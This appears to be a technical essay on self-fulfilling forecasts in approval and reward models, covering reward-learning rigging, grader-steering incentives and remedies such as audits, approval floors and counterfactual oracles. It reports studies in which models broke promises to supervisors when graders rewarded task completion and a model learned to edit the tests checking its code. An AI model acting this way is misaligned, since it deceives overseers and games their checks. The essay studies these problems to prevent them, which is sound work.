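A predictor will choose a forecast for its effect only if training gives it the ability and the tendency to do so. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) describes a general-purpose prediction machine and the self-fulfilling forecasts it might make. In a reply, *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), John_Maxwell argues that a predictor would not seek out such forecasts by default.

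John_Maxwell replies that machine learning treats data about itself like any other data. A stock analyst who realises that calling some shares overvalued would make investors sell them might look for a column that would still be true after people had read it. John_Maxwell argues that this search is an extra step that somebody would have to build. A plain predictor produces an output from its input data, which cannot include its own forecast because it has not made the forecast yet.

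One commenter, evhub, doubted that the predictor would continue to choose forecasts without regard to their effects. If its data include enough about itself, it needs a model of its own behaviour, and it already contains the machinery that produces that behaviour. Training tends to favour simple models, and reusing that machinery to model the behaviour is simpler than storing a second copy.

Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced the disagreement to how the predictor learns. If a predictor trains on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, its forecasts cannot change that data, so training does not favor self-fulfilling ones. If its loss instead depends on what happens after it makes a forecast, training favors versions whose forecasts come true. John_Maxwell replied that the second arrangement sounded more like reinforcement learning and was not the design in question. Approval models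 that developers keep retraining on new ratings are closer to the second arrangement.

A predictor can tend towards self-fulfilling forecasts without any foresight. Demski gave the example of a person who often does what the machine predicts. The person's behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the regularity, and the two settle into a pattern without either aiming for it.

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy describes a toy model in which a machine predicts either A or B each round. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time, and when it predicts B, B always happens. The machine assumes that outcomes occur at a fixed rate, unaffected by its predictions, and it predicts B as often as it currently estimates that B occurs. If it predicts B a share s of the time, B occurs a share s + 0.01(1 − s) of the time, which is slightly more than s whenever s is below 1. The machine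 therefore ends up always predicting B. An observer might conclude that it chose B as the more reliable self-fulfilling prediction, although it assumes that its predictions have no effect.

### Incentives that training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of question experimentally in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve a learner's performance, revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour given unlimited capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. In their terms, an approval model nearly always has an incentive to change overseers, so the important question is whether the training method reveals it.

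In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero. The best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness at the next step. That forecast adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now but makes the next prediction easier. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by staying near zero, because it adjusts each forecast to the data it has received without accounting for how the forecast changes later data.

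The result changed when Krueger and colleagues kept the same loss function but added an outer loop called population-based training. This method trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to make the false forecast gets easier data, scores well and is copied. Large populations often failed the test, and more frequent replacement made failure more likely.

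This behavior can also arise without an outer loop. In the second test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more now but reduces the reward on the next move by a full point. The learner is set up to count only the present reward, so it should always defect. Yet Q-learning, a standard method, cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs with no outer loop. The learner usually repeats its last move, so cooperation tends to follow cooperation, and Q-learning attributes to the present move a benefit that the previous one produced.

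Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which showing readers an article makes them more interested in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see gradually leave. Population-based training made click predictions more accurate sooner, and it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. The researchers designed the simulation so that readers would change under any recommender, but population-based training increased the change only once accuracy had passed about 60%.

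Developers of approval models may run an outer loop without thinking of it as one. Suppose they try several versions, each with its own group of overseers, wait for the overseers' habits to settle, and keep the version whose forecasts had the lowest squared error. On the candour curve, they would keep a version that forecasts 1 over an accurate one that forecasts 0.9, even if neither version represents why it wins or loses. This is an inference from the toy experiments, but keeping the version with the lowest error is an ordinary way to choose between models.

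### Steering a reward model that is still learning

A policy can also gain by influencing what the reward model will learn. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it. Their running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and lets a parent's answer settle which career is worth pursuing. Banking gives ten times the reward. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

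Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable because the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to learn. A stricter standard is that the process be uninfluenceable, so that the right reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent's questions reveal but do not change. The child's process meets this standard if the parents always agree.

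A process can be unriggable and still go wrong. Suppose a chess program is rewarded for winning, and a coin flip decides whether it plays white or black. Before the flip, the program can reverse the reward so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Its chance of being rewarded for white's victory is one half either way, so reversing the reward rigs nothing on average. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program reverses the reward and deliberately loses.

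The researchers then trained agents in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct one.

| What the parents will say | What the agent did | Reward by its own reckoning | True reward | Reward available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the agent knows it | Walked to the mother to hear the answer, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
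| Both "doctor", and the agent knows it | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the detour wastes four steps under either reward function, since the agent could have gone straight to the money. The agent makes it anyway because only the mother's spoken answer makes banking count in full. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward in this way. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept such a loss. The second case is more worrying for approval models because the agent avoids feedback that it correctly expects to be unwelcome.

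They add that a learning process that people can modify as it runs is almost certainly riggable. Any approval model that developers update with new ratings fits this description. But their agent knows exactly how the learning works and plans for the reward function it will end up with. A policy in standard RLHF trains against one reward model at a time and gets no reward for its effect on the next one. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present but mostly hidden, and longer tasks or selection between versions could reveal it.

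Even if the agent could not influence what the reward model learns, designers would still have to decide which of a person's changing preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues compare two natural answers, using their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. One is to add up Bob's reactions as he has them. His later enthusiasm then outweighs his first objection, so over more than two steps the best policy is always to push the theories on him. The researchers argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to this objective.

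The other answer is to learn Bob's preferences once, at the start, and keep using them. This protects Bob if he starts as a sceptic. But if he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep feeding them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also give a more realistic example, in which a therapy chatbot learns what a patient endorses during a bad period and then encourages the same unhealthy thoughts after he might have begun to question them.

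They examine eight possible objectives. Each either permits influence that people would object to or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the system's best option. Bad influence can't be identified from the mathematics because, they point out, the same numbers can also describe a change that most people would welcome. Similarly, overseers who come to value candour may have the same response map as overseers who come to need flattery.

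### Models that side with their grader

To steer its grader, a policy would first have to act on beliefs about what the grader approves. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that some models do act on such beliefs. A model that aims to follow its developers' wishes and one that aims for a high grade behave alike whenever the developers and the grader want the same thing, so the researchers made those preferences conflict. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users or company leaders preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The difference in behaviour between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

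They applied the method to four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents described conflicts among users, company leaders and European law, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

The same tendency affected honesty. In one test, a model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

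| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents gave company leaders the opposite preference. The late version was therefore more honest than the other version when it believed honesty would earn the reward, and much less honest when it did not. The gap also widened on a second test, about falsifying reports.

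Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to edit the tests meant to check its code. On one coding style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

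These experiments are directly relevant to the loop between forecasts and approval because changing a model's forecast of approval changed its behaviour accordingly. But the o3 results come from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the rise was weaker on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also had to refine the documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably.

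The results in the table do not show steering. The invented documents fixed the grader's preferences, so the models could not change them. A model that aims only for a high grade on the current task would produce the same results, even though it would have no reason to influence later grades. Højmark and colleagues note that some models might instead seek approval as a means to another goal, such as avoiding modification, and their method does not distinguish these motives. A test for steering would need a grader whose standards shift with the answers it receives, as in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, and would check whether the model accepts worse grades now to make good grades easier to get later.

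## Changing the feedback so that bad equilibria disappear

A policy that never tries to influence its overseers can still end up at 10% approval for candid answers, because the response map has an equilibrium there. Smaller training steps and better starting points do not remove that equilibrium. To remove it, developers have to change the feedback that follows a given forecast. The calculations below apply such changes to the candour curve. Both the curve and the calculations are illustrative.

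### Mixing in independent verdicts

An audit is a label produced independently of the forecast and of the habits it has created. The auditors might be people who have never used the assistant, or they might judge a criticism by whether the user's plan later succeeded. Suppose developers replace a share e of the labels for candid answers with audits, and the auditors approve of candour 90% of the time. The remaining labels still come from overseers whose approval follows the candour curve f, so the average label is

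(1 − e)f(p) + 0.9e.

A forecast is self-fulfilling when this equals p. Substituting the formula for f and collecting terms gives

(p − 0.9) × [e + 1.5(1 − e)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)] = 0.

The forecast of 0.9 solves this for every e, because auditors and overseers agree there. The lower equilibria are the points where the square bracket is zero, which means

(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6) = −e / (1.5(1 − e)).

Without audits, the right side is zero and the solutions are 0.1 and 0.6. As e grows, the right side falls and the two solutions move towards each other, reaching about 0.18 and 0.52 at e = 5%. The left side has a minimum of −0.0625 at p = 0.35, and the right side reaches that value when e is 3/35, or about 8.6%. With any larger share of audits, neither solution exists and 0.9 is the only equilibrium.

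So few audits are enough because they raise the forecast, and the higher forecast makes ordinary overseers approve more often too. At the low equilibrium with 5% audits, ordinary overseers approve of about 15% of candid answers, up from 10%.

When the audit rate is just above the threshold, the forecast escapes the bad equilibrium slowly. With 10% audits, a forecast that starts at 0.1 takes 38 rounds of retraining to pass 0.85. After 15 rounds it is at 0.38 and rising by less than 0.01 per round, so developers could easily conclude that the audits had failed. With 20% audits, the same rise takes 12 rounds. Developers could stop auditing once the forecast was safely above 0.6, because it would then rise to 0.9 on the original curve.

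In a batch of 10,000 labels, 8.6% is about 860 audits. Developers could collect fewer audits and give each one more weight, since the equilibria depend only on the audits' share of the total weight. If 100 audits replaced 100 ordinary labels, giving each audit about 9.3 times the weight of an ordinary label would reach the threshold. With only 100 audits, sampling error would typically move the average label by just a quarter of a point.

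Audits fail if the auditors are not independent. If half of them use the assistant and have picked up the overseers' habits, the threshold doubles to about 17%. Auditors also need candid answers to judge, so an assistant that has stopped giving candid answers would first have to produce some through exploration.

### When the auditors prefer flattery

Now suppose that auditors approve of only 10% of candid answers. They may see each criticism without its context and find it rude, or the company may count an answer as good if the user comes back the next day. The equation becomes

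(p − 0.1) × [e + 1.5(1 − e)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)] = 0.

This time the equilibrium at 0.1 remains, while those at 0.6 and 0.9 move toward each other, meet at 0.75, and vanish once e passes 3.3%. Removing the good equilibrium takes less than half the share of bad audits that removing the bad one takes of good audits, because 0.9 is closer than 0.1 to the border at 0.6.

The table gives the threshold for auditors with different opinions.

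| Auditors' approval of candour | Share of audits above which one equilibrium remains | Forecast at that equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.6% | 0.90 |
| 80% | 10.3% | 0.87 |
| 70% | 13.1% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 3.3% | 0.10 |

The slope condition that Oesterheld and colleagues give for a single fixed point would require more audits than any of these. The map must be a contraction, meaning that its slope is everywhere less than 1 in absolute value. Audits multiply every slope by 1 − e, and the candour curve's steepest slope is 1.245, so the audit share must exceed 1 − 1/1.245, or about 19.7%. The condition is therefore sufficient for a single equilibrium but not necessary.

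The extra audits are useful because auditing more than 19.7% lets developers know, before they collect any verdicts, that there will be only one equilibrium whatever the auditors think. If the auditors approved of about 60% of candid answers, ensuring a single equilibrium would take nearly that whole share. But that equilibrium can still be a bad one. If the auditors approve of 10% of candid answers, it is at 0.1.

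### How deposit insurance stops a run

Developers could instead guarantee a minimum approval rate for candid answers. This is modelled on deposit insurance, which Diamond and Dybvig analysed as a way to prevent bank runs. In the earlier example, 50 of the bank's 100 depositors need their money early, and the other 50 join a run only because they would get nothing if they waited.

Suppose the government insures the deposits and pays for this with a tax. If more than 50 people withdraw, it taxes each $1.20 withdrawal down to the original $1. Each person who leaves then takes only $1 out of the project, and the project doubles the rest, so everyone who stays gets $2. A patient depositor is better off waiting no matter what the others do, so nobody runs and the government never has to collect the tax.

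A bank could also protect itself by refusing withdrawals after the fiftieth. This works perfectly if the bank knows how many people will need their money, but if 60 people turn out to need it, ten of them cannot get it. A government avoids this problem because it can set the tax after seeing how many people have withdrawn, whereas a bank that pays people in order of arrival cannot take money back from those it has already paid.

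The insurance costs nothing only if depositors believe in it. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a private insurer would need reserves large enough to back its promise, while a government can rely on its power to tax. They also prefer a binding commitment over leaving rescues to a central bank's discretion, because doubts about whether the central bank will step in can themselves start a run. In the 1930s, the Federal Reserve did little of the lending that could have helped.

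A promise can also be too small. Dybvig said in an interview with Washington University's Olin Blog (2017) that deposit insurance is good and complete deposit insurance is better.

### A floor under approval

Developers of an approval model could guarantee a floor m for the average label on candid answers. If overseers approve of a smaller share of these answers than m, developers raise the average label to m before they retrain the model. The forecast then moves to the larger of m and f(p).

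With a floor of 0.65, the only equilibrium is 0.9. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.1. Overseers approve of 10% of candid answers, and developers add 55 points. The assistant then acts on a forecast of 0.65, and once habits have settled, overseers approve of 66% without any added points. Further retraining raises the forecast to 0.9. Developers have to add points only once to keep their promise, because approval then stays above the floor.

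With a floor of 0.5, the forecast jumps from 0.1 to 0.5 and stays there. Overseers approve of 47.6% of candid answers at that forecast, so developers have to add 2.4 points every round, indefinitely. That approval rate is much better than 10% but far short of 90%. To reach 90%, the floor has to be above 0.6 so that it puts the forecast in the upper basin.

A floor can also be too high. A floor of 0.95 holds the forecast above the natural equilibrium of 92.8% approval, so developers again have to make up the difference forever. They would not know in advance where the border lies, but if they are still making up the difference long after habits have settled, the floor is in the wrong place.

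Deposit insurance works because depositors change their behaviour as soon as they believe the government's promise, so the government never has to pay. An approval model, however, learns only from labels, and announcing a floor doesn't produce any. Developers who start at the bad equilibrium therefore have to carry out the promise, and their willingness to follow through matters more than their reputation for doing so.

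People are likely to complain just after the first adjustment, when the assistant is suddenly candid and they are still used to soothing answers. If developers respond by retraining on the unadjusted labels before approval has passed 60%, the forecast falls back to 0.1. The figures above assume that each round lasts until habits settle. With shorter rounds, developers would have to keep adjusting the labels for longer.

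Guarantees also encourage abuse. Diamond and Dybvig's bank holds a riskless project, but they warn that if managers could secretly choose how much risk to take, deposit insurance might affect that choice. They expect that insurance would still be worth having but would also need regulation. The equivalent for an assistant is careless criticism. Suppose overseers approve of 80% of careful criticisms and 40% of careless ones. If developers guarantee both kinds at least 65% approval, the advantage of taking care shrinks from 40 percentage points to 15. The guarantee should therefore cover only criticisms that pass a separate accuracy check, which requires extra work.

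### Leaning against the forecast

Central banks change the feedback in another way, by responding to inflation according to a rule. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a rule that raises the American interest rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation and also responds to output. The Taylor principle is that the interest rate should rise by more than inflation does.

A single equation is enough to derive it. Measure inflation π as its distance from the target, and let x be the inflation that people expect in the next period. In a simple economy, the interest rate equals a constant r plus x, because lenders want compensation for expected inflation. The central bank sets the rate at r + φπ. The two rates must be the same, so φπ = x, or

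π = x/φ.

This is a response map from expected inflation to actual inflation, with slope 1/φ. If people expect inflation to be 3 points above target and φ = 1.5, actual inflation is only 2 points above target, so they lower their expectation. If φ = 0.5, actual inflation is 6 points above target, so they raise it. Learning leads to the target only if φ is above one, which is the Taylor principle. Woodford (2001) reports in *The Taylor Rule and Optimal Monetary Policy* that Bullard and Mitra found that the same principle determines whether learning converges in a fuller model that includes output.

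Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, objects that this does not settle what happens when people look further ahead. If φ is 1.5, inflation can be one point above target today because people expect it to be 1.5 points above next period, 2.25 the period after, and about 58 after ten periods, and every step satisfies the equation. The usual theory excludes such paths because they explode, but Cochrane points out that no economic principle rules out exploding inflation, and that hyperinflations have happened.

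To exclude these paths, a government would have to commit to policies under which markets could not clear. Cochrane describes this as a threat to "blow up the economy". He finds the threat implausible, because governments know how to end high inflation without doing that. But if people expect an orderly end to the inflation, the whole path up to that end remains an equilibrium. He finds no proposal that gives the government both a sensible policy and a unique equilibrium.

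A further problem is that interest rates cannot fall below zero when people can hold cash. Suppose r is 2% and the inflation target is zero. If inflation starts at −0.5%, the equation takes it to −0.75%, −1.1% and −1.7%. The rule then gives a negative interest rate, but the central bank can only set zero, and this limit creates a second equilibrium with inflation at −2%.

McCallum (2008), in *Inflation Determination with Taylor Rules*, accepts the point about exploding paths but denies that it matters in practice. People have to learn how the economy behaves from past data, and those who do so by least squares have no chance of converging to an exploding path. McCallum was answering an earlier version of Cochrane's paper, which called such tests "almost philosophical" and argued that economists need a different model. Angeletos and Lian (2023), in *Determinacy without the Taylor Principle*,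 instead remove the other equilibria by introducing small imperfections in what people remember and in how they coordinate over time. Only the equilibrium that the Taylor principle selects remains, even if the principle doesn't hold.

### A response rule for graders

A developer could apply a similar rule to approval. Suppose she adds k points to the average label for candour for every point by which the forecast is below 0.9, and subtracts them if it is above. The approval model then trains on

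f(p) + k(0.9 − p).

By the same algebra as for audits, the lower equilibria disappear once k exceeds 0.094. With k = 0.1, she would add eight points when the forecast is 0.1 and nothing when it is 0.9.

This rule is cheaper than audits because it needs no auditors, but for the same reason it provides no evidence that 0.9 is the right target. If the developer set the target at 0.1, the rule would remove the good equilibrium, just as audits would if the auditors liked flattery. The rule turns the developer's opinion into feedback, and the approval model will then look well calibrated against labels that she has adjusted.

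Cochrane's objection has little force against this use of a rule. McCallum's reply applies because an approval model fits past labels and does not choose today's forecast by reasoning about an endless series of later forecasts. The developer also makes the adjustment in every round, so she does not need a threat.

The objection does rule out some other designs. A developer might announce that she will throw away all the feedback unless approval of candour reaches 90%. If she never does it, the model learns nothing from the announcement, because it produces no labels. She might instead set labels that double each departure from the target, so that any wrong forecast keeps moving further away. With a target of 0.9, a forecast of 0.8 would lead to 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 and finally 0. Approval cannot fall below zero, just as the central bank cannot set a negative rate, so the forecast would stay there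 and zero would be a new bad equilibrium.

Cochrane's concern would apply again if the system could plan ahead. An AI overseer that expected grading to keep getting harsher might grade harshly now, and each step could be consistent with the next.

### Fresh labels and corrected reward models

Current training methods were mostly designed to fix overoptimisation, where the policy exploits a reward model's mistakes. Some also change the response map, while others change only learning's path across it.

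Fresh labels from the same overseers change only the path to an equilibrium. They keep the forecast close to current approval, which may itself be wrong. But needing fewer labels makes other remedies more affordable. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Google DeepMind that updates the reward model and the language model as each new choice arrives, and uses the reward model's estimated uncertainty to decide what to explore. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. By extrapolation, Asghari, Chute and colleagues expect one million labels to match the standard method's results with a billion. If 8.6% of labels had to be audits, 20,000 labels would require about 1,700 audits and 200,000 would require about 17,000.

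How developers use old labels also matters. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of training the reward model in each round: on the latest labels, on a sample from all rounds, or on all the labels collected so far. Training on all the labels worked much better than the other two, though with most methods the gains became small after three rounds. Their simulated judge used the same standard in every round, so old labels were as valid as new ones.

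Real overseers' old labels may record what they thought before the assistant changed their habits. If developers pool all the labels, these early ones make up a smaller share each round, so pooling mainly slows the change in the forecast. If developers reserved a fixed share of every training set for early labels, those labels would act as audits. By the earlier calculation, a 10% share would remove the bad equilibrium if overseers originally approved of 90% of candid answers.

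Ackermann and colleagues correct the reward model without new labels. As the policy changes, they retrain it on the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs of answers that the new policy is more likely to produce. In a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, a larger reward model scored the resulting summaries higher than reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training.

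It is unclear how much of this gain comes from the reweighting. In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying too much, so a pair that had become 1,000 times more likely got less than 1% more weight. They also changed the drift penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate run, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%.

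When a forecast is self-fulfilling, reusing the original labels makes the map flat, because the labels no longer respond to the forecast. The map then has one equilibrium, at whatever overseers thought when they gave the labels. This protects candour if they valued it then, but if they disliked it, reusing the labels preserves that dislike even after they would have changed their minds. Carroll and colleagues call this problem reward lock-in.

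Wang and colleagues also avoid new human labels, but they take their labels from the reward model's own scores. The improved reward model raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chatbot answers, from 51.7% to 54.2%. Suppose, as a simplification, that developers mixed such labels with ordinary ones, and that a share s of all the labels repeated the forecast p. The average label would be sp + (1 − s)f(p). For any s below one, this equals p exactly when f(p) = p, so the equilibria stay where they were and the forecast only moves towards them more slowly.

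### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

The drift penalty in RLHF changes the map, because it limits how far the forecast can move the policy from a reference policy, normally the one that training started from. To see the effect, we need an example with an explicit policy. Take the earlier one, in which overseers approve of 60% of soothing answers and of a share 0.2 + 0.7c of candid ones, where c is the share of answers that are candid. If the reference policy is candid in a share c₀ of its answers, the penalised policy settles where

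log(c/(1 − c)) = log(c₀/(1 − c₀)) + (0.7c − 0.4)/β.

The last term is how far candid answers lead in approval, divided by the penalty weight β. The table shows where repeated retraining can settle.

| Candid answers in the reference policy | Stable share of candid answers, β = 0.1 | Stable share of candid answers, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 50% | 2% or 92% | 24% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% |

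Any β above 0.175 guarantees a single equilibrium, because the slope of this map is at most 0.175/β. But if the reference policy is candid half the time, the heavier penalty removes both the good equilibrium and the very bad one, and leaves only one, at 24%. A reference policy that is candid 90% of the time does better, and even the lighter penalty then excludes the bad outcome. As with audits, a strong enough remedy guarantees a single equilibrium, but whether that equilibrium is good depends on the standard that developers chose.

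These weights apply only to a reward measured as an approval rate. Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 and Ackermann and colleagues used 0.05, but their reward models used other scales, so we can't tell from either figure which side of the threshold a real system is on.

A heavy penalty also prevents useful learning. Wolf and colleagues penalised drift from the policy at the start of each round, and compared restarting each round from the original policy with continuing from a later one. Restarting was more robust but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from later versions often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

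The penalty no longer removes any equilibrium if developers move the reference to the latest policy each round, as Ackermann and colleagues do. It then limits only the size of each step, and the steps can add up to any distance. In the candour example, a policy that starts out candid less than 57% of the time would drift towards never being candid, and one that starts above 57% would drift towards always being candid. Changing β would change only the speed of the drift. Developers who move the reference to keep the reward model accurate would therefore need audits or a floor to remove the bad equilibria.

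## Training that gives no credit for influence

Developers can also change what the learner gets credit for without changing the response map. In an earlier example, a predictor forecast 85% approval, actual approval was 74.5%, and the predictor still scored better than it would have with the accurate forecast of 70%. Several training methods would remove that gain, but most of them do nothing about bad equilibria.

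### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

An oracle, in AI safety, is a system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle" that earns a score only when people never see its answer. A random draw hides a small share of the answers. When an answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and applies a proper scoring rule. Otherwise the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is therefore

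I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity it predicts, S is the score, and I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if not. The best answer is the average value of F when nobody reads the forecast. No answer can change that average, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing people.

The drawback is that the model predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecast was hidden. Publishing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of its hidden value plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. For example, a company that would have earned 6 with its forecast hidden got a published forecast of 6 and earned 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5. The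 formula implies that the network's published forecasts end up 3.75 too low on average.

A warning can be useful even if publishing it makes it inaccurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. No published forecast is accurate for them, because a forecast above 70% brings the care that lowers their risk to 20%, and a forecast of 70% or lower leaves their risk at 90%. A predictor that maximises its score would forecast exactly 70%, which is only 20 points too low, but the patients would not get the extra care. If patients without a forecast get no extra care, a counterfactual oracle would forecast 90%. That forecast would be 70 points too high but very useful, because the patients would get the extra care.

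*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about any question about future risks, where people want the answer to make itself false. In its version of the oracle, the answer is hidden only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

Hiding answers works only for some questions. If people ask whether a treatment will work, somebody has to give the treatment even when the answer is hidden, or there is no outcome to score the answer against. The method also requires that people not respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. Otherwise, the first oracle's best answer would take into account the effect of the second oracle's answer, which people might read.

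An approval model's forecast is harder to hide from overseers. Suppose the assistant ignored the forecast in 1% of conversations and developers trained the model only on ratings from those conversations. Overseers would still have formed their habits in the other 99%, so at the low equilibrium they would approve of only 10% of candid answers. Developers would need a separate group of overseers whose assistant never acted on the forecast, which amounts to training entirely on audits. If that group approved of 70% of candid answers, the model would always forecast 70%, and on the candour curve the main group's approval would settle at 71.8%. The forecast could not fall to 10%, but it would stay slightly too low, and approval would not rise to 90%.

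### Treating the data as given

Other methods keep the forecast in use but ignore its influence when they update it. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse several of them. If q stands for f(p), the expected squared error of a forecast p is, as before,

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

A learner that follows the full slope of this error counts the effect of p on q. In the earlier example, where the slope of the response map was 0.3 and the self-fulfilling forecast was 0.7, the error has a slope of −0.12 at 0.7. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the error, so the learner moves away from the accurate forecast. A stop-gradient holds q at its current value while the learner calculates the slope. The slope is then 2(p − q), which is zero at 0.7, so the learner stays there. In general, it stops only where p = f(p).

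Ordinary gradient descent already gives forecasts no credit for influencing outcomes, which is why it passed Krueger and colleagues' first test. Methods that try out different forecasts and reinforce the ones that scored well do give this credit, because each forecast's score includes its effect on the outcome. The same approval model could therefore be accurate or exaggerate, depending on the training method.

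Oesterheld and colleagues point to a related reinforcement learning method called "decoupled approval", which Uesato and colleagues introduced in 2020. It samples the action the system takes independently of the action the overseer rates. If taking an action distorts the ratings, that action therefore gets no special credit for the distortion.

Full retraining, in which each new forecast is the best fit to the latest data, is formally called repeated risk minimisation. Oesterheld and colleagues use a two-player game to describe the forecasts that retraining leaves unchanged. One player chooses p to predict q, and the other chooses q to predict f(p). If they choose at the same time, the Nash equilibria are exactly the self-fulfilling forecasts. If the first player instead chooses before the second and anticipates the response, she picks the score-maximising forecast, but a stop-gradient in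 effect prevents her from choosing first.

No-regret learning compares a forecaster's whole record with that of a rival that knows f(p) in each round but has to predict the outcomes that the forecaster's own forecasts brought about. A forecaster that kept forecasting 85% while approval stayed at 74.5% would lose to this rival by 0.011 in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under some continuity conditions, average regret shrinks to zero exactly when the average gap between forecast and outcome does. The result depends on the choice of rival, because if the rival's own forecasts could also change the outcomes, a forecaster would have to maximise its score to avoid regret.

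A prediction market reduces the incentive by dividing the influence among many traders. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues use, each trader submits a forecast and earns a score, and the public forecast is the average weighted by each trader's capital. For squared error, a trader with a share w of the capital misreports by

p − f = w × f′ × (p − ½),

where f and its slope f′ are taken at the market's forecast. With a slope of 0.3 and a self-fulfilling forecast of 70%, a single trader who made up the whole market would say 85%, while each of 100 equal traders would say 70.1%. If one trader is much larger than the rest, the market's forecast can still be wrong, although the small traders' own forecasts will be nearly right. Averaging 100 copies of one approval model would probably not have the same benefit, because training that changed all the copies together would control the whole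 market.

All of these methods lead to forecasts that are self-fulfilling or nearly so, but none selects a good one. On the candour curve, a stop-gradient learner that starts at 0.55 still ends at 0.1. A no-regret forecaster could alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever.

Oesterheld and colleagues still think stop-gradients could be safer, because the equilibrium then depends on accidents such as the starting point rather than on optimisation. That is a good reason to use them against manipulation, but developers would still need another remedy for the bad equilibrium. An outer loop that kept the training method with the best total score would also undo the protection.

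### Forecasters who compete

The hospital could try to avoid the problem of influence by asking for two forecasts, one of the risk with extra care and one of the risk without it. A forecast affects patients only through the choice of care, so it can't affect the outcome once that choice is fixed. But the hospital can check only the forecast for the option it chooses, so a forecaster can use the other one to steer the choice.

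Suppose a forecaster honestly reports a 20% risk with care and a 90% risk without it. The hospital gives the care, and her expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If she instead reports a 95% risk with care, the hospital withholds it, so nobody tests that false forecast, and her accurate forecast of 90% has an expected squared error of only 0.09.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule solves this problem for a single forecaster if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best and the rule treats all outcomes alike. Rewarding the forecaster according to how well things turn out can solve it, but someone would first have to value every outcome. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that giving every option some chance of being chosen also works. For the hospital, this would mean sometimes withholding care that it believed a patient needed.

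Hudson overcomes the impossibility by scoring two or more forecasters together. If there are n forecasters, forecaster i receives

s(pᵢ, q) − (the average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other n − 1 forecasters),

where s is an ordinary proper score, q is the true probability under the chosen option, and each p is a forecast for that option. The scores always add up to zero. Steering the hospital towards more predictable deaths raises everyone's ordinary score equally, so nobody gains from it.

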